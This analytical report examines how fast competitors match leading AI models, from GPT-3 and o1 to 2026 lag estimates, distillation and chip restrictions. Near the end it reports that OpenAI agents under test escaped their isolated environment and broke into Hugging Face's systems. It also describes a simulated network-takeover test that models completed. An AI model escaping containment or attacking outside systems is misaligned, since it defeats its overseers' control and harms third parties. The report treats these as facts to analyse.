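Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises what Ben Cottier had found by late 2022 from case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. It took 23 months for an equally good model to become available to outsiders. This was OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3 and offered to researchers who applied.

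The seven months run from the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, so the public saw a lag of more than eighteen months. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, fourteen months before Gopher was finished. Seven months is the most useful figure for judging the effect of the news, because that is how long DeepMind had after the paper came out, though it had already begun scaling up its language models.

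Most followers were short of computing power. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million in all, counting experiments and failed attempts. As far as he could tell, only companies with more than $10 million in funding, sometimes working with universities or governments, built anything comparable in the next two years. The second obstacle was finding engineers who had trained models of that size. Ideas and data were much smaller obstacles, since OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas, and collecting the text cost far less than processing it.

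OpenAI had also published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. Cottier thinks that knowing all of them saves a replicator about 8% of its computing costs. Meta spent a total of about $6 million on OPT-175B, roughly an eighth of GPT-3's cost. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Anyone who waited two years would have had those chips, whether or not OpenAI had published.

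### What the news was worth to Google and DeepMind

Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and data. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, and that making language models bigger would improve them so predictably. Once they had it, they built the large models Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. They resemble the firm in the quitting model that could do the work but doubted it was worth the cost.

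Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both laboratories' work on large language models by six months, and he is 90% confident that the true figure is between one month and eighteen. If so, DeepMind would have needed thirteen months instead of seven to catch up if it had not known about GPT-3, so the existence proof nearly halved its catch-up time. Few other estimates of this kind exist for any technology, but this one rests on thin evidence. Cottier started from how far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend in training computation, which ranged from two months to two years depending on how he read the trend.

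He then asked people who had worked on such models. One said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said it "did add an organizational push", though his colleagues had started scaling up soon after he joined in October 2019. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, so by her account the news removed less doubt.

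Cottier ranked publicity as the factor that most sped up imitators, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. The publicity came after the paper, which OpenAI had written to avoid attention. Hardly anyone searched the web for GPT-3 until 11 July 2020, more than six weeks after publication. Searches peaked within the next two weeks, when people with early access posted examples of GPT-3 writing code. Physicists had likewise ignored the Zurich superconductor recipe for months until a conference talk convinced them. Cottier could not tell whether Google and DeepMind responded to the paper, to the excitement or to something they had heard privately, so his six months may include some mobilization.

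### Could anyone have copied GPT-3 sooner?

In July 2020 a group of volunteers, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, founded EleutherAI to make a public replica of GPT-3. Stella Biderman, its executive director, later told a US Senate forum that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling innovation. They knew that GPT-3 worked, and they had a written description of its design and settings. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a first-hand account of the project, lists a series of models ending with GPT-NeoX-20B. When it came out, it was the largest English language model that anyone could download, with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

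The cloud company CoreWeave had given EleutherAI free computing, but not enough to train a full replica of GPT-3. Sid Black, who led the work on GPT-NeoX, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to train one and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought that was optimistic, because the team had never faced the problems that appear at full scale. Phang and colleagues also describe volunteers who lost interest or delivered late. EleutherAI knew that GPT-3 worked and had most of the method, but after about a year and a half it was still far short of GPT-3.

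People around EleutherAI have objected that the 23 months are a poor measure of ability, because some groups could have replicated GPT-3 and chose not to. The objection applies to the companies, but not very well to EleutherAI. Nine models that met Cottier's definition of GPT-3-like came before OPT-175B, and none was a copy. Their developers made them larger, trained them in other languages, or changed the method, because a novel model is more useful and easier to publish than a replica.

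Meta's schedule also supports the objection. Cottier estimates that the company took 78 days to go from starting the project to having a trained model, and then about four months to publish. Meta therefore had not started for roughly the first 16 of the 23 months. The delay depended more on when someone with enough chips wanted a replica that outsiders could use than on how hard it was to make one.

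OPT-175B may also not have been a good replica of GPT-3. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on fourteen tests, just within the margin Cottier allowed for counting the two as equal. Readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse, and he replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not count it as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, the lag was longer than 23 months.

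### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI published *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) on 12 September 2024, the day it released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. Before answering, o1 writes out its reasoning in a long chain of thought. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, it solved about 74% of the problems on the first try.

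Rivals therefore learned that the scores were reachable, what general approach had reached them, and that more of either kind of computing would improve results. They could also read o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems, where it corrected its own mistakes and tried a different approach when one failed. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the model's size, the training data or how it had rewarded the model.

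OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary. It wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning without exposing users to it, but it also cited competitive advantage. A rival with millions of raw chains could have trained its own model to imitate them. Hiding the chains left rivals with the knowledge that the method worked and a broad hint about what it was.

Outsiders could draw some conclusions from the hint. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, described o1 as the familiar "let's think step by step" technique applied during training as well as in use. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison traced that technique to a May 2022 paper.

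### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with a paper on how it was made. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained to predict text but not to answer questions. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for correct formatting.

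The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others in its group. It took each attempt's reward, subtracted the group's average, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

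After 10,400 rounds of training, with 32 problems in each, the model's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and consider alternatives, much as OpenAI had said o1 did. The researchers called this version R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so they used further stages of training to make R1.

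Each company ran its own tests, so small differences in the next table mean little. R1's lead on the AIME is less than one problem out of fifteen.

| Test, one attempt per problem | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

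Little of what DeepSeek needed had to come from OpenAI.

| What a follower needed | What OpenAI disclosed | What DeepSeek had already |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to think it would work | Scores, and steady gains from more computing | A goal that many laboratories shared |
| A training algorithm | That it was large-scale reinforcement learning | GRPO, which it had published in February 2024 |
| A strong base model | Nothing | V3, which it released in December 2024 |
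| Reasoning text to learn from | A few samples | Text from the web, and later R1-Zero's own attempts |

The base model explains much of the difference in speed. A company had to pay for an enormous new training run to match GPT-3, but it could match o1 by adding a comparatively cheap training stage to a model it already owned. By DeepSeek's own figures, which leave out its earlier experiments, that stage took about $294,000 of computing, on top of nearly $6 million for its base model, V3. A company that already has a base model can act on news of a rival's result within weeks.

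### Other laboratories and the same idea

Other companies released reasoning models at around the same time as DeepSeek. DeepSeek let the public try an early one, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Alibaba released QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model, about a week later, and Google followed with a "thinking" version of Gemini in December. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published Kimi k1.5, which used a method similar to R1's, on the same day as R1.

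So many laboratories may have matched o1 at once because it showed them what to try, or because the ideas and base models were ready and several would have got there without OpenAI. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with o1's researchers, *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Sequoia is an investor, and such introductions tend to flatter, but GRPO's date shows that DeepSeek was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before it could have read about o1.

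Some rivals also had earlier warning. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which staff thought promising for mathematics. In July 2024, it reported on the project's successor, Strawberry, which became o1. If rivals took these reports seriously, the count should start before September 2024, and catching up took longer than four months.

The followers finished close together, but this does not favour either explanation. Laboratories would finish close together whether they had all started when they heard the same news or had all been working on the problem for a year. Their starting dates would settle the question, but the companies have not published them.

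Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on its way to o1. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality. But DeepSeek already knew when it did this work that some version of the idea had succeeded. In its first paper on R1, it credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought.

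That paper also described two methods that had not worked. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning instead of the final answer, and the other searched through possible solutions the way AlphaGo searches through moves. OpenAI's announcement had ruled out neither. In terms of the model with four possible routes, DeepSeek knew that at least one route led to the goal but still had to test several. o1 probably gave DeepSeek the confidence to keep testing and to put a large model through a long training run. For a company already so close, that confidence more likely saved months than years.

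### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

If R1 had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, its match with o1 would show the value of access more than the value of an existence proof. Nine days after R1's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. OpenAI did not publish the evidence at the time. Its terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models.

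Guo and colleagues reply to part of this. They say V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text at that stage. They also say V3-Base had seen a great deal of worked reasoning, which let it produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to choose between.

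The denial does not fully address the charge, because a developer could leave OpenAI's text out of the early training and still use it later, when teaching a model to answer questions. R1's later training stages did use a small set of written reasoning examples. The researchers say that R1-Zero produced them, and that people and DeepSeek's own V3 rewrote them to be easier to read.

Copying is least likely to explain the gain from 15.6% to 77.9%. At that stage the model received only problems and a verdict on each answer, with no examples to imitate, and OpenAI was hiding the text most worth imitating. Distillation could have improved the starting point, but by how much is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison with a base model trained on a web free of chatbot answers.

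### One month apart in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack in which they must break into a network and take it over. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it by May.

OpenAI almost certainly had not learned from Anthropic's success. If it had, this would be one of the fastest imitations on record. Meta needed 78 days to train OPT-175B from a published design, including 33 for the training run. OpenAI could have adjusted the last stages of GPT-5.5's training in a few weeks, but it must have built most of the model before the institute reported on Mythos. The two companies had similar chips and methods and were both training models to write and test software, so they reached the same point at nearly the same time.

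The month is also the time between tests. The institute can test a model only once a developer hands it over, so either company may have had the ability for some time beforehand. OpenAI would presumably have finished the 32 steps in May even if Anthropic had kept its result secret. The actual and counterfactual catch-up times were both about a month, so the demonstration saved almost no time.

### What developers say about copying

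In a 2023 interview with the Chinese business publication *36Kr*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that replicating a model from public papers and code takes few training runs and costs little, while research takes many experiments and more skilled people. In July 2024, two months before o1's release, he told the same publication that keeping a model closed gives a developer only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He thought the important gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and that China would always be a follower unless it closed that gap.

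The cheap replication Liang describes depends on papers and code. OpenAI published neither for o1, so in his terms much of the work on R1 was research. His company, DeepSeek, already had the people and the base model for it. DeepSeek released R1's method and parameters, which is consistent with his views on secrecy.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast in January 2026 that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, but that their makers had not shown they could produce something new on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind all these models. He said that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. Altman drew the same contrast in a December 2024 post, without giving a number.

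The costs do not support a ratio anywhere near that size, at least for whole models. Meta's replica cost about 12% as much as GPT-3 on Cottier's estimates. If the newer chips were six times as efficient, the replica would have cost up to 73% as much on the old chips, close to the 65% that Mansfield and his colleagues found for ordinary products. But Hassabis was talking about ideas, and the cost of finding one includes the cost of all those that failed. Once researchers at Google had published the transformer in 2017, anyone could use it without repeating their search.

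A follower can get an idea for free and still have to pay for most of the computation. DeepMind learned from GPT-3 within seven months, then trained Gopher with nearly twice as much computation as OpenAI had used for its model.

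## How far followers trail the best AI models, and what cutting their access does

The races to match GPT-3 and o1 are only two cases, and each had its peculiarities. Several organisations now estimate the lag across many models. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. Because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, people also treat these figures as estimates of how far China trails the United States.

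Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one general estimate and several narrower ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models can hack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates individual Chinese models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, calculates lags from a commercial index of test scores. The highest figure, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is a projection from November 2026.

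| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since 2023, many tests | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January, many tests | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
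| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, projected | Up to 9 months |

The two GLM models come from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The lag appears to grow in the table mostly because the sources measured different things in different ways.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. By that score, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch counted back to the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

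That figure depends on a generous rule. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of its data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its index. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the best score rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points equals about seven months of progress, so the same data can support a lag of four, six or seven months.

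Small differences in score can also produce large differences in estimated lag, because the best score rises in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If it had scored two points less, it would have fallen just short of GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week, was eight months behind, which also corresponds to about August 2025. CAISI and Epoch may therefore disagree less about how good the Chinese models were than their headline figures suggest.

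The measured lag depends on the test too. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on another specialised test, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

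Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers work harder at raising their public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may not run the models properly.

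A model can match a recent rival and still be far from the best. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All of these comparisons leave out models that leading companies have not released.

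A reasonable summary of the estimates is that followers trailed the best AI models by four to eight months in the first half of 2026. None of these estimates shows how much longer followers would have taken if they had not known what the leaders' models could do.

### What cheaper computing does by itself

A follower can match a given model without learning anything from its maker, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image-recognition system that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute the fall to better chips, which doubled the computing power a dollar buys about every two years, and better algorithms, which in image recognition halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months.

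If both trends hold, the cost of reaching a fixed standard halves about every six and a half months. The next table shows how long a follower with a smaller budget would have to wait before it could afford to match a leader's current model.

| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | Wait |
|---|---|
| One-half | 6.5 months |
| One-quarter | 13 months |
| One-tenth | 22 months |
| One-hundredth | 43 months |

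Language models may not follow the same trend, but the one example that Pilz and colleagues give is close to it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. If so, the cost halved about every seven months.

Lower costs also help the leader, who can train a better model with the same money by the time the follower can afford today's best one. A follower with half the leader's budget would therefore stay about six and a half months behind for as long as the ratio between their budgets stayed the same. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which lengthens the lag. Followers catch up completely only where performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in recognising handwritten digits.

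On these assumptions, a follower with roughly 45% to 65% of the leader's budget should trail by four to eight months, even if it learned nothing from the leader's success. But better algorithms help only developers who know about them, so part of the fall in cost depends on methods spreading through papers and people who change jobs. If costs fell only because chips got cheaper, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about six and a half years.

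Chinese developers have done much better than the table predicts. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If language-model algorithms had improved only as fast as image-recognition algorithms, they would have taken more than two and a half years to make up an elevenfold difference. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and algorithms for language models may have improved faster. Even so, Moonshot probably had some other advantage, such as unusually good engineers or training data that someone else had paid to produce.

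### What followers take from American models

American companies say some of the data came from them. Their models' outputs may contain worked solutions and code as well as answers, all useful for distillation. The Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that American developers now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that can train on the resulting models' outputs avoids much of that computing. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

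In September 2026 Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Earlier in the year it had made similar accusations against four companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by an American think tank, gives the totals from those disclosures: at least 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If so, MiniMax wanted the new model's outputs as well as the knowledge that a better model existed.

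In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models further. OpenAI was hiding o1's raw reasoning by then, but the finished answers were still useful for training.

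The documents are better evidence that distillation is common than that it explains how quickly China's best models improve. Many of the cases Reuters describes involve small, specialised models that are cheap to run. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

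People disagree about how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, made a rough estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation.

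The changes in the gap over time fit either side's account. According to SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of Epoch's scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, whose largest gains came from reinforcement learning, not from copied answers. By November 2025 the gap had tripled, even though Chinese companies could still use American models. SCSP cautions that these scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

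Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

### What happened when access became harder

In the autumn of 2026, American companies restricted distillation and the American government tightened access to chips, which made two of the four kinds of help harder to get. Anyone could still read news of what the best models could do.

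If the lag now grows, Chinese developers were probably relying heavily on access and computing power. If it stays the same, they were relying more on their own skill, published methods or the knowledge that the goal was reachable. A steady lag would not show which of these three mattered, because a company that loses access to Claude keeps all of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a loophole found in August that had exposed their models' reasoning. They also improved their detection of distillation. Anthropic began charging for suspicious requests even when its model refuses to answer them. It says its measures have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%, though they may not work for long, and that they might cost it about 5 to 7% of its revenue. A company that believed rivals could catch up just from knowing that something works would have little reason to risk losing that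 much.

If the figure of 180 million messages in five months is right, the companies were collecting about 36 million a month, and a cut of 90 to 99% would still leave between 360,000 and 3.6 million a month. The researchers in Shanghai used fewer than 11,000 examples, and the small model that learned from DeepSeek's used 800,000. Matching a leading model takes far more than that, and many messages are no use for training, but what remains could help a developer that chose its questions well. Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects.

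At about the same time, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting advanced processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Chinese companies had been doing. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. On 16 November the US government announced that it would further restrict China's access to chips.

Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, one of Nvidia's new Rubin processors does at least 25 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, and has twice the memory. DeepSeek is nevertheless adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

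### Whether the lag has grown

So far the evidence that the lag has grown is weak. The nine-month projection assumes that restrictions on distillation and chips will slow Chinese developers, so it cannot also be evidence that they have. Tom's Hardware supports the projection partly with Epoch's finding of a six-to-seven-month lag, but that finding covers only hacking. In July, before most of the restrictions, AISI found a lag of four to seven months on hacking, which it described as an improvement on the six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. Epoch's October figure is within AISI's July range, so although the two organisations used different tests, their results don't show a jump in the lag.

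Artificial Analysis's index scores from June and November are not comparable, because it changed its method in between, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. In June, Claude Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 60 points to 51. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, by 65 to 47, so the apparent gap doubled from 9 points to 18. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored lower than GLM-5.2 had in June, and it is unlikely to have been a weaker model.

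It is also too early to measure the effect of the restrictions. A model released in October or November probably learned from data its developer had collected months before, and trained on chips rented under the old rules. The restrictions should show up most clearly in models whose training began after September, few of which can have been released yet. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing data, because both happened in the same few months. American developers may also have sped up for unrelated reasons. The 2025 gap tripled without any such restrictions, so one bad season for Chinese models would be weak evidence that the restrictions had slowed them.

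ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, provides a cleaner comparison, though a small one. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap, and that a company relying on it would struggle to overtake the leader. He also acknowledged that giving it up was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance still knew what American models could do, so his admission suggests that access to them had helped in ways that this knowledge alone did not. But the remarks come from a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, and nobody has published a figure for how far behind the company fell.

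Zhang's reasoning matches that of some experts who compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, followers need a leader that keeps producing new outputs, which also matters to proposals for pacing.

If Khan is right, distillation shortens the lag by at most three to six months, and Chinese developers would be six to twelve months behind without it. That is still shorter than the 23 months before outsiders could use a model comparable to GPT-3. Cheaper computing, published research, Chinese engineering or knowing what was possible could account for the difference. The restrictions can't show how much that knowledge contributed, because they didn't take it away.

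### Do stronger rivals lead to stronger new models?

If seeing a rival succeed helps a developer, its next model should improve more in the areas where its rivals are strongest. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested something close to this with data from LM Arena, a website that rates models by how often people prefer their answers, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. If one model is rated 100 points higher than another, people should prefer its answer about 64% of the time.

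The field became crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. This may be partly because people choosing between two good answers to an everyday question may not notice which model is more capable. The lag could therefore be steady or growing on harder tests.

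Raman and colleagues examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model, comparing the old and new models in eight categories. Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. For every extra 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one gained an extra 4.8 points on average.

A large gap can mean that the developer was weak or that its rival was strong, and only the second bears on existence proofs. Raman and colleagues therefore separated the two with this regression:

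new rating = 0.363 × old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating + adjustments

The adjustments account for each developer's usual strength in each category and for the calendar quarter. The coefficient on the old rating means that if a developer's old model was 10 points weaker than usual in a category, its new one was only about 3.6 points weaker. The coefficient on the rival's rating is statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.116), so Raman and colleagues found no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger new model.

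The result makes a large positive effect unlikely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.15, so when the best rival was 10 points stronger, the developer's next model was at most about 1.5 points better, far short of a point-for-point gain.

The study cannot rule out an existence proof's effect, though, partly because of how it adjusts for time. If every developer learned in the same quarter that a new kind of model worked, and all of them improved as a result, the adjustment for that quarter would absorb the improvement, leaving mostly the differences between categories. The rival's rating also dates from just before the new model came out, when the developer had probably finished most of the training, so a rival's recent success could hardly have affected the model.

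Raman and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their data why developers catch up, and that competition and model development affect each other in ways that are hard to separate. One explanation they offer is diminishing returns, which would make fixing a weakness easier than adding to a strength. Followers could then gain on leaders without learning anything from them.

The effect is also unlikely to show up on the leaderboard. Every developer on it had already built a working chatbot, and none had much reason to doubt that somebody could make one a little better at coding. The quitting model predicts a coefficient near zero for companies with so little doubt.

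## Whether a leading AI project can hide what is possible

In the autumn of 2026, American companies made their models harder to copy but kept publishing what the models could do. Hiding those capabilities as well would be much harder, because news of them can get out in many ways, and a company controls only some of these.

| Channel | What rivals learn about feasibility | What they learn about method |
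|---|---|---|
| Products on sale | Nearly everything | Some, if they question the model enough |
| Benchmark scores | That the score is reachable | Almost nothing |
| System cards | Abilities, and sometimes the pace of progress | Very little |
| Publications | That a result is real, if they can check it | Anything from nothing to all of it |
| Staff who leave | What the company has achieved | Often more than from any other channel |
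| Compute purchases | Only that the buyer expects a return | The scale of the effort |
| Revenue | That customers will pay | Nothing |
| Incidents | What a model can do when something goes wrong | Little |
| Legal reports | Little, since most go to officials | Little |

A product that anyone can try is usually the most convincing evidence that something is possible. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, shares in its Chinese competitor Zhipu fell 35% between 15 and 17 July. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) thinks investors had learned that another credible supplier existed, though he warns that other news was also moving prices that week.

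A company can show that something is possible without explaining how it was done. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's researchers credited new general-purpose techniques and hours of thinking time but gave no technical details. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, can also reveal how fast a company is progressing. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes Anthropic's estimate that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times.

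Publications vary the most in how much they reveal. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of physicists then published about a million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof, but not the 1,147-page explanation. According to a hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, within hours other groups were using AI to write their own explanations. The code showed them the method of the proof, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

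People who change jobs can take that kind of method with them. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on o1, to work on its own reasoning models.

Spending and sales are weaker clues. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The plan showed how much they expected from larger models, but not what any model could do. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion after Kimi K3 came out, partly because of its recurring revenue, but a model that a company keeps for itself has no sales.

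A company can also reveal a capability by accident. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Reporting laws mostly inform governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is vague enough for a company to leave a working internal system out of its reports.

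### Announcing a capability but withholding the model

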